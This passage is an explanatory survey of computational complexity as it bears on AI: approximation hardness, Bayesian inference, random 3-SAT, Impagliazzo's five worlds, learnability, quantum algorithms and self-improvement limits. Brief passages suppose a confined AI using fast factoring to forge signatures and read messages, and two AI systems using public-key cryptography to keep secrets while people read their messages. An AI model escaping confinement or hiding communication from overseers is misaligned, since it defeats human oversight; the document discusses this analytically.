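| Largest clique | Slightly better than a factor of n | A factor of n^0.99 |

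*On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026) gives the figures for cuts and covers, and nobody has proved whether an efficient algorithm can achieve the guarantees in either gap. The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, would close both gaps. It concerns puzzles in which each constraint links two variables and the value of either determines the value of the other. The conjecture is that even when some assignment of values satisfies 99 percent of the constraints, it can be NP-hard to find one that satisfies 1 percent. If it is true, the best guarantees an efficient algorithm can give are 0.878 for cuts and 2 for covers, unless P equals NP.

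OpenAI's release of AI-written mathematics in October 2026 includes a claimed proof of this conjecture. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) lists a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Xie did not run that check, and nobody had yet peer-reviewed any of the manuscripts.

None of the NP-hardness results in the table assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), but some other limits on approximation do. These limits are now in doubt because AI systems produced purported disproofs of ETH in the same month. One such limit concerns finding the k points in a network with the most links among them. Theorists had used ETH to rule out polynomial-time approximation within certain factors that grow with the network. Brunner and colleagues treat ETH as refuted and rely instead on an older, weaker conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. It holds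 that, for any fixed exponent c below 1, such as 0.99, no algorithm solves every formula of length L in 2^(L^c) steps. Under this assumption, a similar limit for the k-point problem still holds, with a somewhat smaller factor.

They also show that if the Satisfiability Hypothesis is true, there is a fixed fraction below 1 such that no algorithm, even one that takes 2^(m^0.99) steps, can guarantee more than that fraction of the best result for a 3-SAT formula with m conditions. Accepting a nearly perfect answer would then save little time in the worst case.

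### Estimating causes from evidence

Cognitive scientists often explain perception and reasoning as Bayesian inference, which works out how probable each possible cause is, given the evidence. Exact inference in a Bayesian network is NP-hard, so many add that the brain only approximates it. Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij (2011) reject this answer in *Bayesian Intractability Is Not an Ailment That Approximation Can Cure*, citing proofs that approximation is also intractable for Bayesian networks in general. They accept that brains may use the proposed methods, but calling the methods approximate does not explain how brains could run them fast enough.

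A short construction shows why approximation fails. Take any 3-SAT formula, toss a coin to set each of its variables, and toss one more coin for an extra variable X. Suppose the evidence is that one of two things happened:

- X came up true, and the formula is satisfied.
- X came up false, and all the formula's variables came up true.

If the formula has k solutions, k equally likely outcomes fit the evidence with X true and exactly one fits with X false, so the probability that X is true given the evidence is k/(k + 1). For the small formula, which has nine solutions, this is 0.9. The probability is 0 if a formula has no solution and at least 1/2 if it has any, so a fast method that could always estimate such probabilities to within 0.2 would solve 3-SAT quickly.

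A common approximate method draws random cases and keeps those that match the evidence. With 100 variables and a single solution, only two outcomes in 2¹⁰¹ match, so the method would need about 10³⁰ draws to find a match. If the evidence occurred one time in a hundred, a million draws would leave about 10,000 matches, enough to estimate the answer to within about a percentage point. Approximate inference is therefore tractable when the evidence is not too improbable and the method can draw cases quickly.

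Another useful restriction is on treewidth, which measures how far a network's links are from forming a tree. If n variables have c possible values each and the treewidth is w, exact inference takes roughly n × c^(w+1) steps. For 1,000 yes-or-no variables and a treewidth of 10, that is about two million steps, far fewer than the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations of values. This is another case of fixed-parameter tractability. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij recommend that modellers look for quantities like treewidth that stay small and state the restrictions openly.

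The same applies to an AI that diagnoses illnesses or faulty machines. If P differs from NP, the AI cannot have a fast method that gives good estimates for every network and every piece of evidence. It can still reason well where each symptom has few causes, or where the evidence is common enough to have appeared many times before.

### Where random formulas are hardest

Kwisthout and his co-authors changed the problem by restricting the input. Another approach keeps all the inputs but asks how hard a typical one is, which requires specifying how the inputs arise. The most studied case is random 3-SAT, in which each condition is chosen at random from all the possible ones. Experiments by David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque in 1992 showed that the difficulty depends on the number of conditions per variable. When there are few, nearly every formula has many solutions and a solver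 soon finds one, but when there are many, almost no formula has a solution and a solver runs into contradictions early. The running time peaks in between, near the ratio at which formulas switch from usually having a solution to usually having none, which is about 4.27 conditions per variable for long formulas.

A simple calculation gives an upper limit for this ratio. Each of the 2ⁿ settings meets a random condition with probability 7/8, so a formula with r conditions per variable has on average 2ⁿ × (7/8)^(rn) solutions. When r is above 5.19, this number shrinks towards zero as n grows, and almost no formula has a solution. The switch comes earlier, at a ratio of 4.27, because a minority of formulas with enormous numbers of solutions raises the average. At that ratio, a formula with 1,000 variables has on average about 10⁵³ solutions, yet many such formulas have none. The 4.27 figure comes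 from experiments and from calculations by physicists, and nobody has proved it. *Results on a Super Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* (Vyas and Williams, 2020) notes that a 2015 proof establishes a sharp switch for conditions with a large number of literals, k, instead of three.

Some large formulas near the peak can still be solved in practice. In 2002, Marc Mézard, Giorgio Parisi and Riccardo Zecchina introduced a method from the physics of disordered materials that finds solutions to formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables at ratios of about 4.2. The method cannot show that a formula has no solution, which is the task above 4.27. There, the clause-learning solvers that engineers use still need exponential time at any fixed ratio, although the growth is slower at higher ratios.

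Vyas and Williams asked whether random formulas near the switch are as hard as the worst ones. They analysed PPZ, an algorithm from the 1990s that goes through the variables in random order. If a condition forces a variable's value, PPZ uses that value, and otherwise it picks one at random. It repeats this until it finds a solution. PPZ takes about 2^(n(1−s)) steps, where s is its saving over brute force. On its worst inputs, s shrinks in proportion to 1/k, but on random formulas it shrinks no faster than (log k)/k. Typical random formulas are therefore easier for PPZ than the worst case when k is large, though they still take exponential time. The algorithms that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in October 2026 would, if correct, be faster than PPZ in both cases once the formulas are large enough.

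Random formulas also differ from the ones engineers work with, which have structure that solvers exploit. In *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995), the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo warned that the inputs that arise in practice are hard to describe, so results about convenient distributions may be a poor guide to real difficulty. He wanted a theory that covers any distribution a fast program can sample from.

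### Five possible worlds

P can differ from NP even if typical inputs are easy. We can show this for a single problem by putting n extra bits in front of each formula with n variables. If the extra bits are all zeros, the question is whether the formula has a solution. Otherwise, the answer is yes. The new problem is NP-complete, because adding zeros turns any formula into an instance of it. But if the extra bits are random, only one input in 2ⁿ requires any work. Nobody knows whether every problem in NP could be easy in this sense.

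Impagliazzo describes five worlds that differ in which kinds of hardness exist. Each was consistent with what theorists could prove when he wrote, and theorists still use his names for them.

| World | Hard in the worst case | Hard on typical inputs | One-way functions | Public-key cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | no | no | no | no |
| Heuristica | yes | no | no | no |
| Pessiland | yes | yes | no | no |
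| Minicrypt | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Cryptomania | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Impagliazzo illustrates the worlds with a teacher, Professor Grouse, who wants to humiliate the young mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss in class. To do this, Grouse must set a problem that Gauss cannot solve and then show the class the answer. Impagliazzo assumes that the inhabitants of each world know every algorithm that exists there, and he leaves aside whether a polynomial-time algorithm would be fast enough to use.

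In Algorithmica, P equals NP or something equally useful is true, such as that fast randomised algorithms solve every problem in NP. Gauss can answer any question whose answer Grouse could check. An AI could find proofs and designs, and could learn a task from an expert's examples as long as some simple program can do the task. The lecture notes *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds* (Kabanets and Andrews, 2011) sum up this world as "AI rules". Impagliazzo adds that a computer could learn to imitate any person or machine on a network, so no password or code could prove who sent a message. People would have to rely on physical measurements to identify one another.

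Heuristica is a world in which P differs from NP but every problem in NP is easy on typical inputs. Hard inputs exist but are hard to find. Grouse might need a week to find a problem that Gauss couldn't solve in a day, and a year to find one he couldn't solve in a month. An AI would seem almost as powerful as in Algorithmica, and ciphers would be no safer.

But the time it needed could depend on how long somebody had taken to think up the problem, and Impagliazzo shows how this could slow research. Suppose that solving a problem takes twice as long as thinking it up, and that each solution leads to the next problem. If the first problem takes an hour to think up, it takes two hours to solve. The second problem has then taken three hours to reach, so it takes six more to solve. The total time triples with each problem, so ten problems would take almost seven years and twenty would take about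 400,000 years. An AI in Heuristica could therefore do well on isolated questions and still get stuck on a long chain of discoveries. In Algorithmica, the time needed to solve a problem would not depend on how it arose.

Design could be difficult for a related reason. To find the smallest circuit that does a job, a computer must also check that each candidate works on every input. In Heuristica, it could check most circuits quickly, but the smallest ones are exceptional and may be among the rare hard cases.

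Impagliazzo considers Pessiland the worst of the five worlds. Typical inputs are hard for some problems in NP, but there are no one-way functions, so anyone can run an easy computation backwards on typical outputs. Grouse can set problems that defeat Gauss, but he can't solve them either, because Gauss could reverse any fast method of producing hard problems together with their answers. An AI would have no general method for finding proofs or designs, and would make progress slowly, by studying each subject and settling for imperfect heuristics. It could, however, learn to predict most processes by watching them, and compress data almost as far as is possible in principle.

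In Minicrypt, one-way functions exist and Grouse finally wins. He picks a secret number, applies a one-way function to it, and asks Gauss for a number that gives the same result. People could use private codes and digital signatures that no AI could break or forge by calculation, though two people who wanted a private code would first have to exchange some information through a secure channel. Some fast, simple processes would also behave in ways an AI could not learn to predict.

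Cryptomania adds public-key cryptography, which lets strangers agree on a secret even if everyone can read their messages. Grouse and a favourite pupil could choose a problem aloud in class and be the only ones who knew the answer. Groups could count votes without revealing how anyone voted. People could use these methods to keep information from an AI, but two AI systems could also use them to agree on a secret while people read all their messages.

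Impagliazzo thought Cryptomania was closest to the real world, but he called the existence of public-key cryptography "fragile at best" because all the known systems relied on factoring and similar problems. Cryptographers have since built other systems on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* claims a new hardness result for approximating the closest grid point to a given location. Even if the proof is correct, the result concerns worst cases, so it would not show that a lattice cipher is secure with the keys people use.

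### Why learning depends on one-way functions

The five worlds suggest that the ability to learn from examples changes between Pessiland and Minicrypt, where one-way functions begin to exist, rather than where P stops being equal to NP. P versus NP is a less direct guide because hardness proofs such as Blum and Rivest's don't rule out a learner that succeeds by using a larger network or on ordinary data. If one-way functions exist, there are functions that no fast learner can learn from typical data, whatever form its predictions take.

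In 1989, Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant used public-key cryptography to prove a result of this kind. In a public-key system, anyone can encrypt a message, but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. Their argument runs as follows:

1. With the secret key built in, a small circuit can decrypt messages quickly. Decryption is therefore a simple function of the kind that a learner might hope to find.
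2. Suppose a fast learner could learn this function from examples, each pairing an encrypted message with one bit of the original.
3. An attacker could make any number of examples by choosing messages and encrypting them with the public key.
4. The attacker could then run the learner and use its result to predict bits of other people's messages.
5. For the ciphers that Kearns and Valiant used, predicting a bit even slightly better than chance would be enough to break the cipher.

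If the cipher is secure, no such learner exists. Assuming that factoring or related problems are hard, Kearns and Valiant proved this for several simple types of function, including those that small neural networks with a fixed number of layers can compute. Any one-way function is enough to make some fast functions unlearnable, even without public-key cryptography. Other researchers have shown how to turn a one-way function into a pseudorandom generator, and the generator into functions that no fast learner can predict. So in both Minicrypt and Cryptomania, an AI could not learn every fast process by watching it, however much data it had.

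The reverse also holds to a large extent. In 1990, Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin showed that without one-way functions, learning becomes easy in typical cases. Suppose a function takes a short random program and a list of random situations, runs the program on each situation, and outputs the situations with the program's responses. This function is easy to compute. If no function is one-way, a computer can also run it backwards, usually finding a short program that would have produced a given record of situations and responses. By the calculation that applies to small circuits, a short program that fits enough examples will probably predict new ones from the same source.

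This method requires the learner to know how the situations arise. Shuichi Hirahara and Mikito Nanashima removed that requirement in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (2023), assuming there are no one-way functions. Their learner can also handle data sources that change over time and data that no rule fits exactly. They conclude that Pessiland, despite its reputation, would be an excellent place for machine learning. The guarantees are for typical sources, not necessarily all of them.

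These results also affect the Ingenia theorem of van Rooij and colleagues. Its worst-case assumption could be true in Pessiland, but a fast learner there would still succeed on most sources that a fast process could produce. To rule out success on typical sources, van Rooij and colleagues would have to assume that one-way functions exist. Even then, the known examples of unlearnable behaviour come from ciphers and similar constructions, which people cannot learn to predict by watching either.

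## Whether quantum computers would solve NP-hard problems for AI

Most of the limits described so far apply to ordinary, or classical, computers. Popular accounts often wrongly describe a quantum computer as a machine that tries every possible answer at once. If that were accurate, NP-complete problems would be easy for it whether or not P equals NP, and an AI that used one could find every proof of reasonable length, as Gödel's machine could.

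### Amplitudes and interference

In Y Combinator's podcast interview *Scott Aaronson on Computational Complexity Theory and Quantum Computers* (2018), Aaronson calls this picture the most common misconception about quantum computing. A quantum bit, or qubit, gives either 0 or 1 when measured. Until then, its state consists of two numbers called amplitudes, one for each result, and the probability of a result is the square of the size of its amplitude. For 100 qubits, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible results, each with its own amplitude. A quantum computer can easily make all these amplitudes equal and then run a checking program on the whole combination, which physicists call a superposition. But a measurement returns only one result. If the amplitudes are still equal in size, that result is a random setting of the variables, which anyone could get by tossing coins.

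Quantum computers can have an advantage only because amplitudes, unlike probabilities, can be negative. One standard operation turns a qubit certain to give 0 into one with amplitudes of 0.707 for 0 and 0.707 for 1. It turns a qubit certain to give 1 into one with amplitudes of 0.707 for 0 and −0.707 for 1. Suppose a qubit starts at 0 and goes through the operation twice. It can end at 0 in two ways, each with an amplitude of 0.5, and these add up to 1. It can also end at 1 in two ways, but their amplitudes are 0.5 and −0.5, which cancel. The qubit is therefore certain to give 0, although a measurement after the first operation would have given 0 or 1 with equal probability.

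This reinforcing and cancelling is called interference. The designer of a quantum algorithm has to make the wrong answers cancel and the right ones reinforce each other without knowing which answers are right.

### What BQP contains

BQP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a quantum computer can decide in polynomial time with at most a one-in-three chance of error on any input. Repeating the computation and taking a majority vote can make the chance of error as small as desired. BQP includes P, because a quantum computer can run any classical program. It lies within PSPACE, because a classical computer can calculate the probability of any result by adding up the contributions to its amplitude one at a time, which takes polynomial memory but exponential time.

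Nobody knows whether BQP includes all of NP. *Theory of quantum computation* reports the usual conjecture that it does not. Because P lies inside BQP, proving this conjecture would also prove that P differs from NP, so a proof is at least as far off as a solution to the Clay problem. But P could differ from NP even if BQP included NP, in which case NP-complete problems would be hard for classical computers and easy for quantum ones.

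Theorists don't know whether NP includes all of BQP either. In *Updates!*, Aaronson recalls a problem he introduced in 2009, which involves determining how closely one hidden function matches a transformed version of another. An algorithm can look up the functions' values but can't see how they are computed, a setup called a black box or oracle. A quantum computer can solve the problem quickly, and in 2018 Ran Raz and Avishay Tal proved that it lies outside the polynomial hierarchy. If the same is true of some problem without a black box, quantum computers would keep an advantage even if P equalled NP.

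### Searching with Grover's algorithm

In 1996, Lov Grover found a quantum algorithm that speeds up any search in which a program can recognise the solution. If there are N candidates and one of them is a solution, it works as follows:

1. Give every candidate the same amplitude, 1/√N.
2. Run the checking program on the superposition so that it reverses the sign of the solution's amplitude and leaves the others alone.
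3. Calculate the average amplitude m, and replace each amplitude a with 2m − a. A quantum computer can do this to all of them with a short fixed sequence of operations.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 0.785 × √N times, then measure.

Suppose a formula has four variables and only one of its 16 settings works. After step 2, the solution's amplitude is −0.25 and the other 15 amplitudes are 0.25, so the average is about 0.219. Step 3 raises the solution's amplitude to 0.688 and lowers the others to 0.188. The table shows what happens if the computer continues.

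| Rounds | Amplitude of the solution | Amplitude of each other setting | Chance of measuring the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 6% |
| 1 | 0.688 | 0.188 | 47% |
| 2 | 0.953 | 0.078 | 91% |
| 3 | 0.980 | −0.051 | 96% |
| 4 | 0.763 | −0.167 | 58% |

Measuring after three rounds works best, and a fourth lowers the chance of finding the solution. In a large search, each of the early rounds adds about 2/√N to the solution's amplitude, so the number of rounds grows with √N rather than N. If nobody knows how many solutions there are, the computer can run the search several times with different numbers of rounds, as *Applying quantum algorithms to constraint satisfaction problems* (2018) explains.

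### Why black-box search stops at the square root

A quantum algorithm that can only test candidates needs at least on the order of 2^(n/2) steps to search 2ⁿ of them. Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues proved this limit for a random black box in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing* (1996), and Grover's algorithm matches it.

This is because the computer has limited amplitude to spread over the candidates. Suppose an algorithm makes T queries to a black box that contains no solution. In each query, the squared amplitudes of all N candidates add up to at most 1, so over T queries they add up to at most T. Some candidate must therefore receive a total squared amplitude of no more than T/N. Now suppose that candidate is changed into a solution. The change can affect the run only through the amplitude on that candidate, and the combined effect on the final state is at most about 2T/√N.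 If T is much smaller than √N, the final state is almost the same as before, and the computer will usually miss the solution.

The theorem doesn't show that 3-SAT is hard for quantum computers, because a 3-SAT formula is not a black box. An algorithm can read the formula's conditions and use them to rule out many settings at once. A classical search of a black box with 2ⁿ settings needs about 2ⁿ queries, but some classical algorithms solve 3-SAT with n variables in far fewer steps. A quantum algorithm might exploit the conditions in a way that no classical algorithm can.

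Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm for factoring does use structure. To factor 15, for example, we can divide successive powers of 2 by 15. The remainders are 2, 4, 8, 1 and then repeat, so the period is four. Raising 2 to half the period gives 2² = 4, and the numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. For a number hundreds of digits long, the period is far too long to find by listing remainders, but a quantum computer can make the amplitudes interfere so that a measurement reveals it. Nobody has found a comparable pattern in 3-SAT.

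*Theory of quantum computation* gives a common reason for expecting that nobody will find an efficient quantum algorithm for NP-complete problems. Many researchers believe these problems are hard because solving them is essentially unstructured search. This cannot be literally true of 3-SAT, because some classical algorithms exploit its structure to beat brute force, but those algorithms still take exponential time.

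Advance preparation might not help either. Aaronson's doctoral thesis, *Limits on Efficient Computation in the Physical World*, considers quantum advice, which is like the precomputed advice in Karp and Lipton's theorem but consists of qubits instead of bits. He constructs a black box for which BQP does not contain NP even with such advice. This suggests that storing the results of long training in qubits would not get around the search limit, but like the theorem by Bennett and colleagues, his proof covers only black boxes.

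### A formula with 100 variables

For 3-SAT, plain Grover search is slower than good classical algorithms. The table compares several methods on a formula with 100 variables, ignoring constant and polynomial factors.

| Method | Growth | Steps for 100 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every setting | 2ⁿ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| Plain Grover search | 1.414ⁿ | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| Classical random walk | 1.329ⁿ | 2.3 × 10¹² |
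| Best classical bound before October 2026 | 1.307ⁿ | 4.2 × 10¹¹ |
| Random walk with quantum amplification | 1.153ⁿ | 1.5 × 10⁶ |

Even if both machines took the same time per step, plain Grover search would be more than 2,000 times slower than the 1.307ⁿ method. The gap widens as formulas get longer, and the 3-SAT algorithms announced in October 2026 would widen it further if they are correct.

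The last row, from Andris Ambainis's survey *Quantum search algorithms*, combines the two approaches. The classical walk starts from a random setting. It repeatedly picks a condition that fails and changes one of its variables at random, stopping after 3n changes if it hasn't found a solution. Each walk finds a solution with a probability of at least 1 in 1.329ⁿ, so a classical computer has to repeat it about 1.329ⁿ times. A quantum computer can use Grover's method to amplify the successful walks, which takes only about the square root of that many repetitions.

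A square-root speedup roughly doubles the size of the formula that can be solved in a given number of steps, but the number of steps still grows exponentially with the formula's size. With the same combined method, a formula with 1,000 variables could take about 10⁶² steps.

### Error correction and the hardware of late 2026

Quantum steps are also much slower than classical ones, partly because heat and stray fields disturb qubits. A long computation has to spread each logical qubit, the kind an algorithm uses, over many physical qubits and repeatedly check them for errors. A classical computer must use these checks to identify errors fast enough to correct them while the computation runs. Quantinuum (2026), which builds trapped-ion quantum computers, calls this one of the critical challenges in scaling up.

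A quantum computer's slower steps can cancel the advantage of Grover's algorithm. Suppose a quantum computer performs 1,000 Grover rounds a second and a classical data centre tests a trillion candidates a second. The quantum computer catches up only when there are about 10¹⁸ candidates, which take either one about eleven days to search. Adding machines also speeds up the classical search more. A hundred data centres finish in a hundredth of the time, whereas a hundred quantum computers, each searching its own share of the candidates, finish in a tenth.

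*Quantum algorithms* (2023), a survey of applications, concludes that quadratic speedups alone are unlikely to be useful in the foreseeable future unless the overhead of error correction falls substantially. In one study it cites, the classical computing needed for error correction eliminated the advantage.

*From Leaves to Clusters* (2026) estimates the size of the circuit for random formulas with 80 variables and seven literals per condition. The circuit needs only 321 error-free qubits, but an average of 2.7 × 10¹⁷ successive layers of operations. At a million layers per second, that would take about 8,600 years.

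Existing machines run far shorter computations, though they improved quickly in 2026. In July, IBM (2026) announced an experiment with 70 logical qubits and 2,415 operations on pairs of them. The machine took about 15 minutes to draw samples from a distribution that IBM says leading classical methods could not reproduce in a feasible time. The task tested the machine and had no direct use.

In October, Quantinuum announced that a logical qubit on its 98-qubit Helios machine had stored information with about five errors per million rounds of checking. The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026) adds that a simple operation on two logical qubits failed more often, about 70 times in a million. Storage errors fell by a factor of 12 with each larger version of the error-correcting code. Quantinuum projects that about 30,000 physical qubits could provide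 100 logical ones with error rates of one in a trillion, and plans a fully error-corrected computer for 2029.

Even an error rate of one in a trillion would be far too high for the 80-variable search, because each qubit would have about 270,000 errors during the run. If the twelvefold improvements continued, about 14 more of them would make the qubits reliable enough, but each logical qubit would require roughly 900 physical ones. Such a machine would be large but perhaps not impossible to build. The 8,600-year running time is a harder problem, because extra qubits for error correction would not shorten it.

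### Quantum methods for optimisation

Researchers have therefore looked for quantum algorithms that do more than speed up a search. Adiabatic quantum computing, proposed in 2000, represents a problem as a physical system whose lowest-energy state is the best solution. The computer starts in the lowest-energy state of a simple system and gradually changes that system into the one that represents the problem. If the change is slow enough, the computer stays in the lowest-energy state and ends at the solution. The smaller the gap between the lowest energy and the next lowest, the slower the change must be. For some kinds of formula, the gap shrinks exponentially as the formula gets longer, so the method takes exponential time.

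*A provable quantum advantage for approximate optimization via decoded quantum interferometry* (Kramer, Gil-Fuster and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 proof that adiabatic computing can beat every classical algorithm by more than a polynomial factor on certain optimisation tasks. That proof also relies on a black box, so it does not carry over to formulas that an algorithm can read.

The quantum approximate optimisation algorithm (QAOA), from 2014, alternates two short operations. One adjusts the amplitudes according to how good each candidate is, and the other mixes the amplitudes of similar candidates so that they interfere. A classical computer tunes the settings of both. In *Grover-QAOA for 3-SAT*, Zhang, Paredes and colleagues (2024) simulated a variant on thousands of random formulas and found a quadratic speedup over random sampling, which is much weaker than a practical SAT solver.

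In October 2024, Aaronson wrote in *Quantum advantage for NP approximation?* that he had yet to see any evidence of QAOA beating the best classical heuristics on a problem anyone cares about. He later added one exception, a paper with experimental evidence of a modest polynomial speedup on random SAT. He also recalled an early claim that QAOA approximated one NP-hard problem better than any known classical algorithm. After he blogged about it, ten computer scientists found a classical algorithm that did even better.

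### Decoded quantum interferometry

The strongest candidate for a large quantum advantage in optimisation is decoded quantum interferometry (DQI), described in *Optimization by Decoded Quantum Interferometry* (Jordan, Wootters and colleagues, Nature, 2025). Its main example is fitting a polynomial in arithmetic modulo a prime, where numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. Suppose the prime is 101. Each point from 1 to 100 has a list of 50 acceptable values, and the task is to choose a polynomial with ten coefficients that takes an acceptable value at as many points as possible.

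A simple classical method picks ten points, chooses an acceptable value at each, and calculates the one polynomial that takes those values. The polynomial also takes an acceptable value at about half of the other 90 points, so the method succeeds at about 55 points in total. For large problems with the same proportions, DQI succeeds at about 72 percent of the points. Jordan and his co-authors found no polynomial-time classical method that beat 55 percent.

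DQI prepares a superposition in which better polynomials have larger amplitudes. To do this, it has to solve a decoding problem, which means recovering a message corrupted by errors. For polynomials, the message is in a Reed–Solomon code, and engineers have had fast decoders for these codes for decades. The advantage therefore depends on the problem's algebraic structure, as it does in Shor's algorithm.

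*On the Complexity of Decoded Quantum Interferometry* (September 2025) listed as an open question whether DQI provably beats every classical algorithm. Two papers from October 2026 prove that it does in restricted settings. Kramer and colleagues study a version in which algorithms can learn the lists of acceptable values only by querying a black box. With 30 coefficients for every 100 points, DQI gets acceptable values at about 86 percent of the points. A classical algorithm that usually beat 65 percent by any fixed margin would need more than polynomially many queries.

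*Exponential quantum advantages for decoded quantum interferometry in the streaming setting* (Wu and Yang, 2026) does without the black box but limits memory instead of time. It uses a version of the problem that also restricts the polynomial's derivatives, and the computer reads the acceptable values as they arrive. After one reading, a quantum computer can come within 7 percent of the best possible score, with exponentially less memory than a classical computer needs to come within 24 percent. The classical computer needs that memory even if it has unlimited time and can read the data many times. Neither paper rules out a fast classical algorithm with ample memory for the original problem.

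DQI has done less well on problems without algebraic structure. In one such problem, the computer must satisfy as many equations as possible from a long list, with equations such as "an odd number of A, B and C are true". *No Exponential Quantum Advantage for Decoded Quantum Interferometry with Local Quantum Decoders* (Augustino, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2026) studies random problems of this kind in which each variable appears in a fixed number of equations. It proves that local decoders, which work out typical parts of the message from nearby information, fail beyond a certain threshold.

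Physicists predict that simple classical methods work efficiently up to the same threshold. If they are right, DQI with local decoders has no exponential advantage in sampling good solutions to these problems. In the team's simulations, simulated annealing, a classical method that makes random changes and gradually stops accepting those that worsen the solution, beat the limit the team proved for the usual forms of DQI. Decoders that use the whole message at once might still give an advantage, but nobody has found an efficient one that does for these problems.

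DQI also does not overcome the hardness of approximation. Unless BQP includes NP, Håstad's limit of 7/8 for 3-SAT applies to polynomial-time quantum algorithms too. Kramer and colleagues cite a proof that a classical computer with a fast way to solve NP problems could approximately reproduce DQI's output. A practical algorithm for NP problems would therefore probably make DQI unnecessary, but DQI gives no general method for solving them.

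### The claim that quantum computers would enable superintelligence

In *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence* (European Journal for Philosophy of Science, 2024), Grabowska and Gunia argue against the idea that quantum computers will bring about superintelligence. They trace this idea to Bostrom's 1998 paper, which they say linked superintelligence to growth in computing power driven by quantum technology. They also cite later writers, including Ben Goertzel and Roman Yampolskiy, who expected quantum computers to contribute to a technological singularity.

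Grabowska and Gunia argue mainly against hypercomputation, which means solving problems that no algorithm can solve. Some theorists hoped that a qubit could do this because its amplitudes can take infinitely many values and so seem able to store unlimited information. Grabowska and Gunia reply that physics limits how much information a finite region can hold, and that measuring n qubits yields at most n bits. They are right that quantum computers cannot hypercompute, though a shorter argument is that a classical computer can calculate everything a quantum computer does by tracking the amplitudes, even if this takes exponentially long.

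Superintelligence doesn't require hypercomputation, the ability to solve problems that no Turing machine can solve. Bostrom's 1998 definition compares a machine only with people, who cannot solve those problems either. Grabowska and Gunia conclude that "quantum computers cannot contribute to the creation of artificial superintelligence" because physics limits every computer's power. That does not follow, since a machine subject to those limits can still be far more powerful than anything that exists today.

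They also use "quantum supremacy" to mean crossing the limits of computability, and doubt that this is feasible. Physicists usually mean something weaker, that a quantum computer performs a task no classical computer could perform in a reasonable time. IBM's claim about its 2026 experiment is of this kind. At one point the paper states that BQP and NP do not overlap, which is wrong because both contain all of P.

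Grabowska and Gunia are more convincing about learning. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, and researchers have found quadratic quantum speedups for choosing the system's actions. But training also depends on how often the system can interact with its surroundings, which do not respond faster when the system chooses faster. Grabowska and Gunia also find no good evidence for Penrose and Stuart Hameroff's theory that consciousness arises from quantum effects inside neurons. If that theory were true, a classical computer might be unable to imitate a mind. Critics answer that the brain is too warm and wet for such effects to last. They add that if brains were quantum computers, one might expect people to be better at factoring than classical computers, and they are not.

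### What an AI would gain

Aaronson (2026), in *Before we start on quantum*, writes that quantum computing greatly speeds up certain tasks but does little for others. In a December 2025 post, he listed its main known applications as simulating quantum physics and chemistry, breaking much of current cryptography, and eventually bringing modest benefits to optimisation and machine learning.

Factoring is not a bottleneck in building AI. In the comments on *Updates!*, a reader asked what would happen to AI if factoring and SAT both had fast algorithms. Aaronson replied that fast factoring would have "zero direct effect on AI" that he could think of, but a practical algorithm for NP would have a huge one.

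Fast factoring could still help an AI that people were trying to confine. With access to a large quantum computer, it could forge signatures and read messages whose security depends on factoring being hard. Adams's proposal to build barriers out of hard problems would therefore have to use problems with no known fast quantum algorithm, such as lattice problems. Private-key ciphers with long keys would be safer, since a plain Grover search for a 256-bit key takes about 2¹²⁸ rounds.

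Quantum computers could be more useful for simulation. A classical computer that tracks every amplitude of 50 interacting particles with two states each has to store 2⁵⁰ numbers, and each extra particle doubles the total. A quantum computer needs about one qubit per particle, and the number of steps needed to simulate how the system changes grows only polynomially with the number of particles. It could therefore give an AI reliable data on proposed catalysts or battery materials before anyone made them. Finding a system's lowest-energy state can still be hard, as it is for spin glasses. The advantage would be smaller if Hassabis is right that classical learning systems can model most of nature.

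## Whether rising difficulty stops AI from improving itself

The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, leading to what Good called an intelligence explosion. Researchers now call the process recursive self-improvement. Critics reply that each better machine may be harder to design than the last, and some appeal to complexity theory.

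### Naam's two essays

The science-fiction writer Ramez Naam made this argument in two 2014 essays for Charlie Stross's blog. One of them, *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, rejects the "hard takeoff", in which an AI designs ever better successors and becomes godlike almost at once, because most real-world problems do not scale linearly. Chemists have trillions of times more computing power per dollar than in the 1950s, yet they still find molecules hard to model. Even their fastest and least accurate methods take about N² steps for a system of size N, so a trillion times more computing power allows systems only a million times larger.

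Naam supposes by analogy that designing intelligence is also an N² problem. In the original essay, which *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a new AI only 70 percent as intelligent as itself. Branwen objects that the first AI could do better by copying itself. In Naam's revised version, the AI designs a successor 40 percent more intelligent than itself. That successor designs one 19 percent more intelligent than itself, and the gains keep shrinking, so that in total they double the first AI's intelligence.

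The second essay, *Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye*, discusses a chart by Paul Baumbart, a reader who had tried several rules for how difficulty rises with intelligence. Almost every rule steeper than linear made the AI's intelligence level off. Naam thinks difficulty might even rise exponentially, as it does with every known exact method for the travelling salesman problem. He fully believes people could build machine minds, but doubts that those minds would then improve themselves quickly.

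### Working through the model

In Baumbart's chart, intelligence means the ability to do AI research, and a builder at level 1 can create an AI at level 2. Suppose creating an AI at level x takes work proportional to xᵖ, a builder's speed is proportional to its level, and every generation has the same time and computers. A builder at level a can then create an AI at level 2 × a^(1/p).

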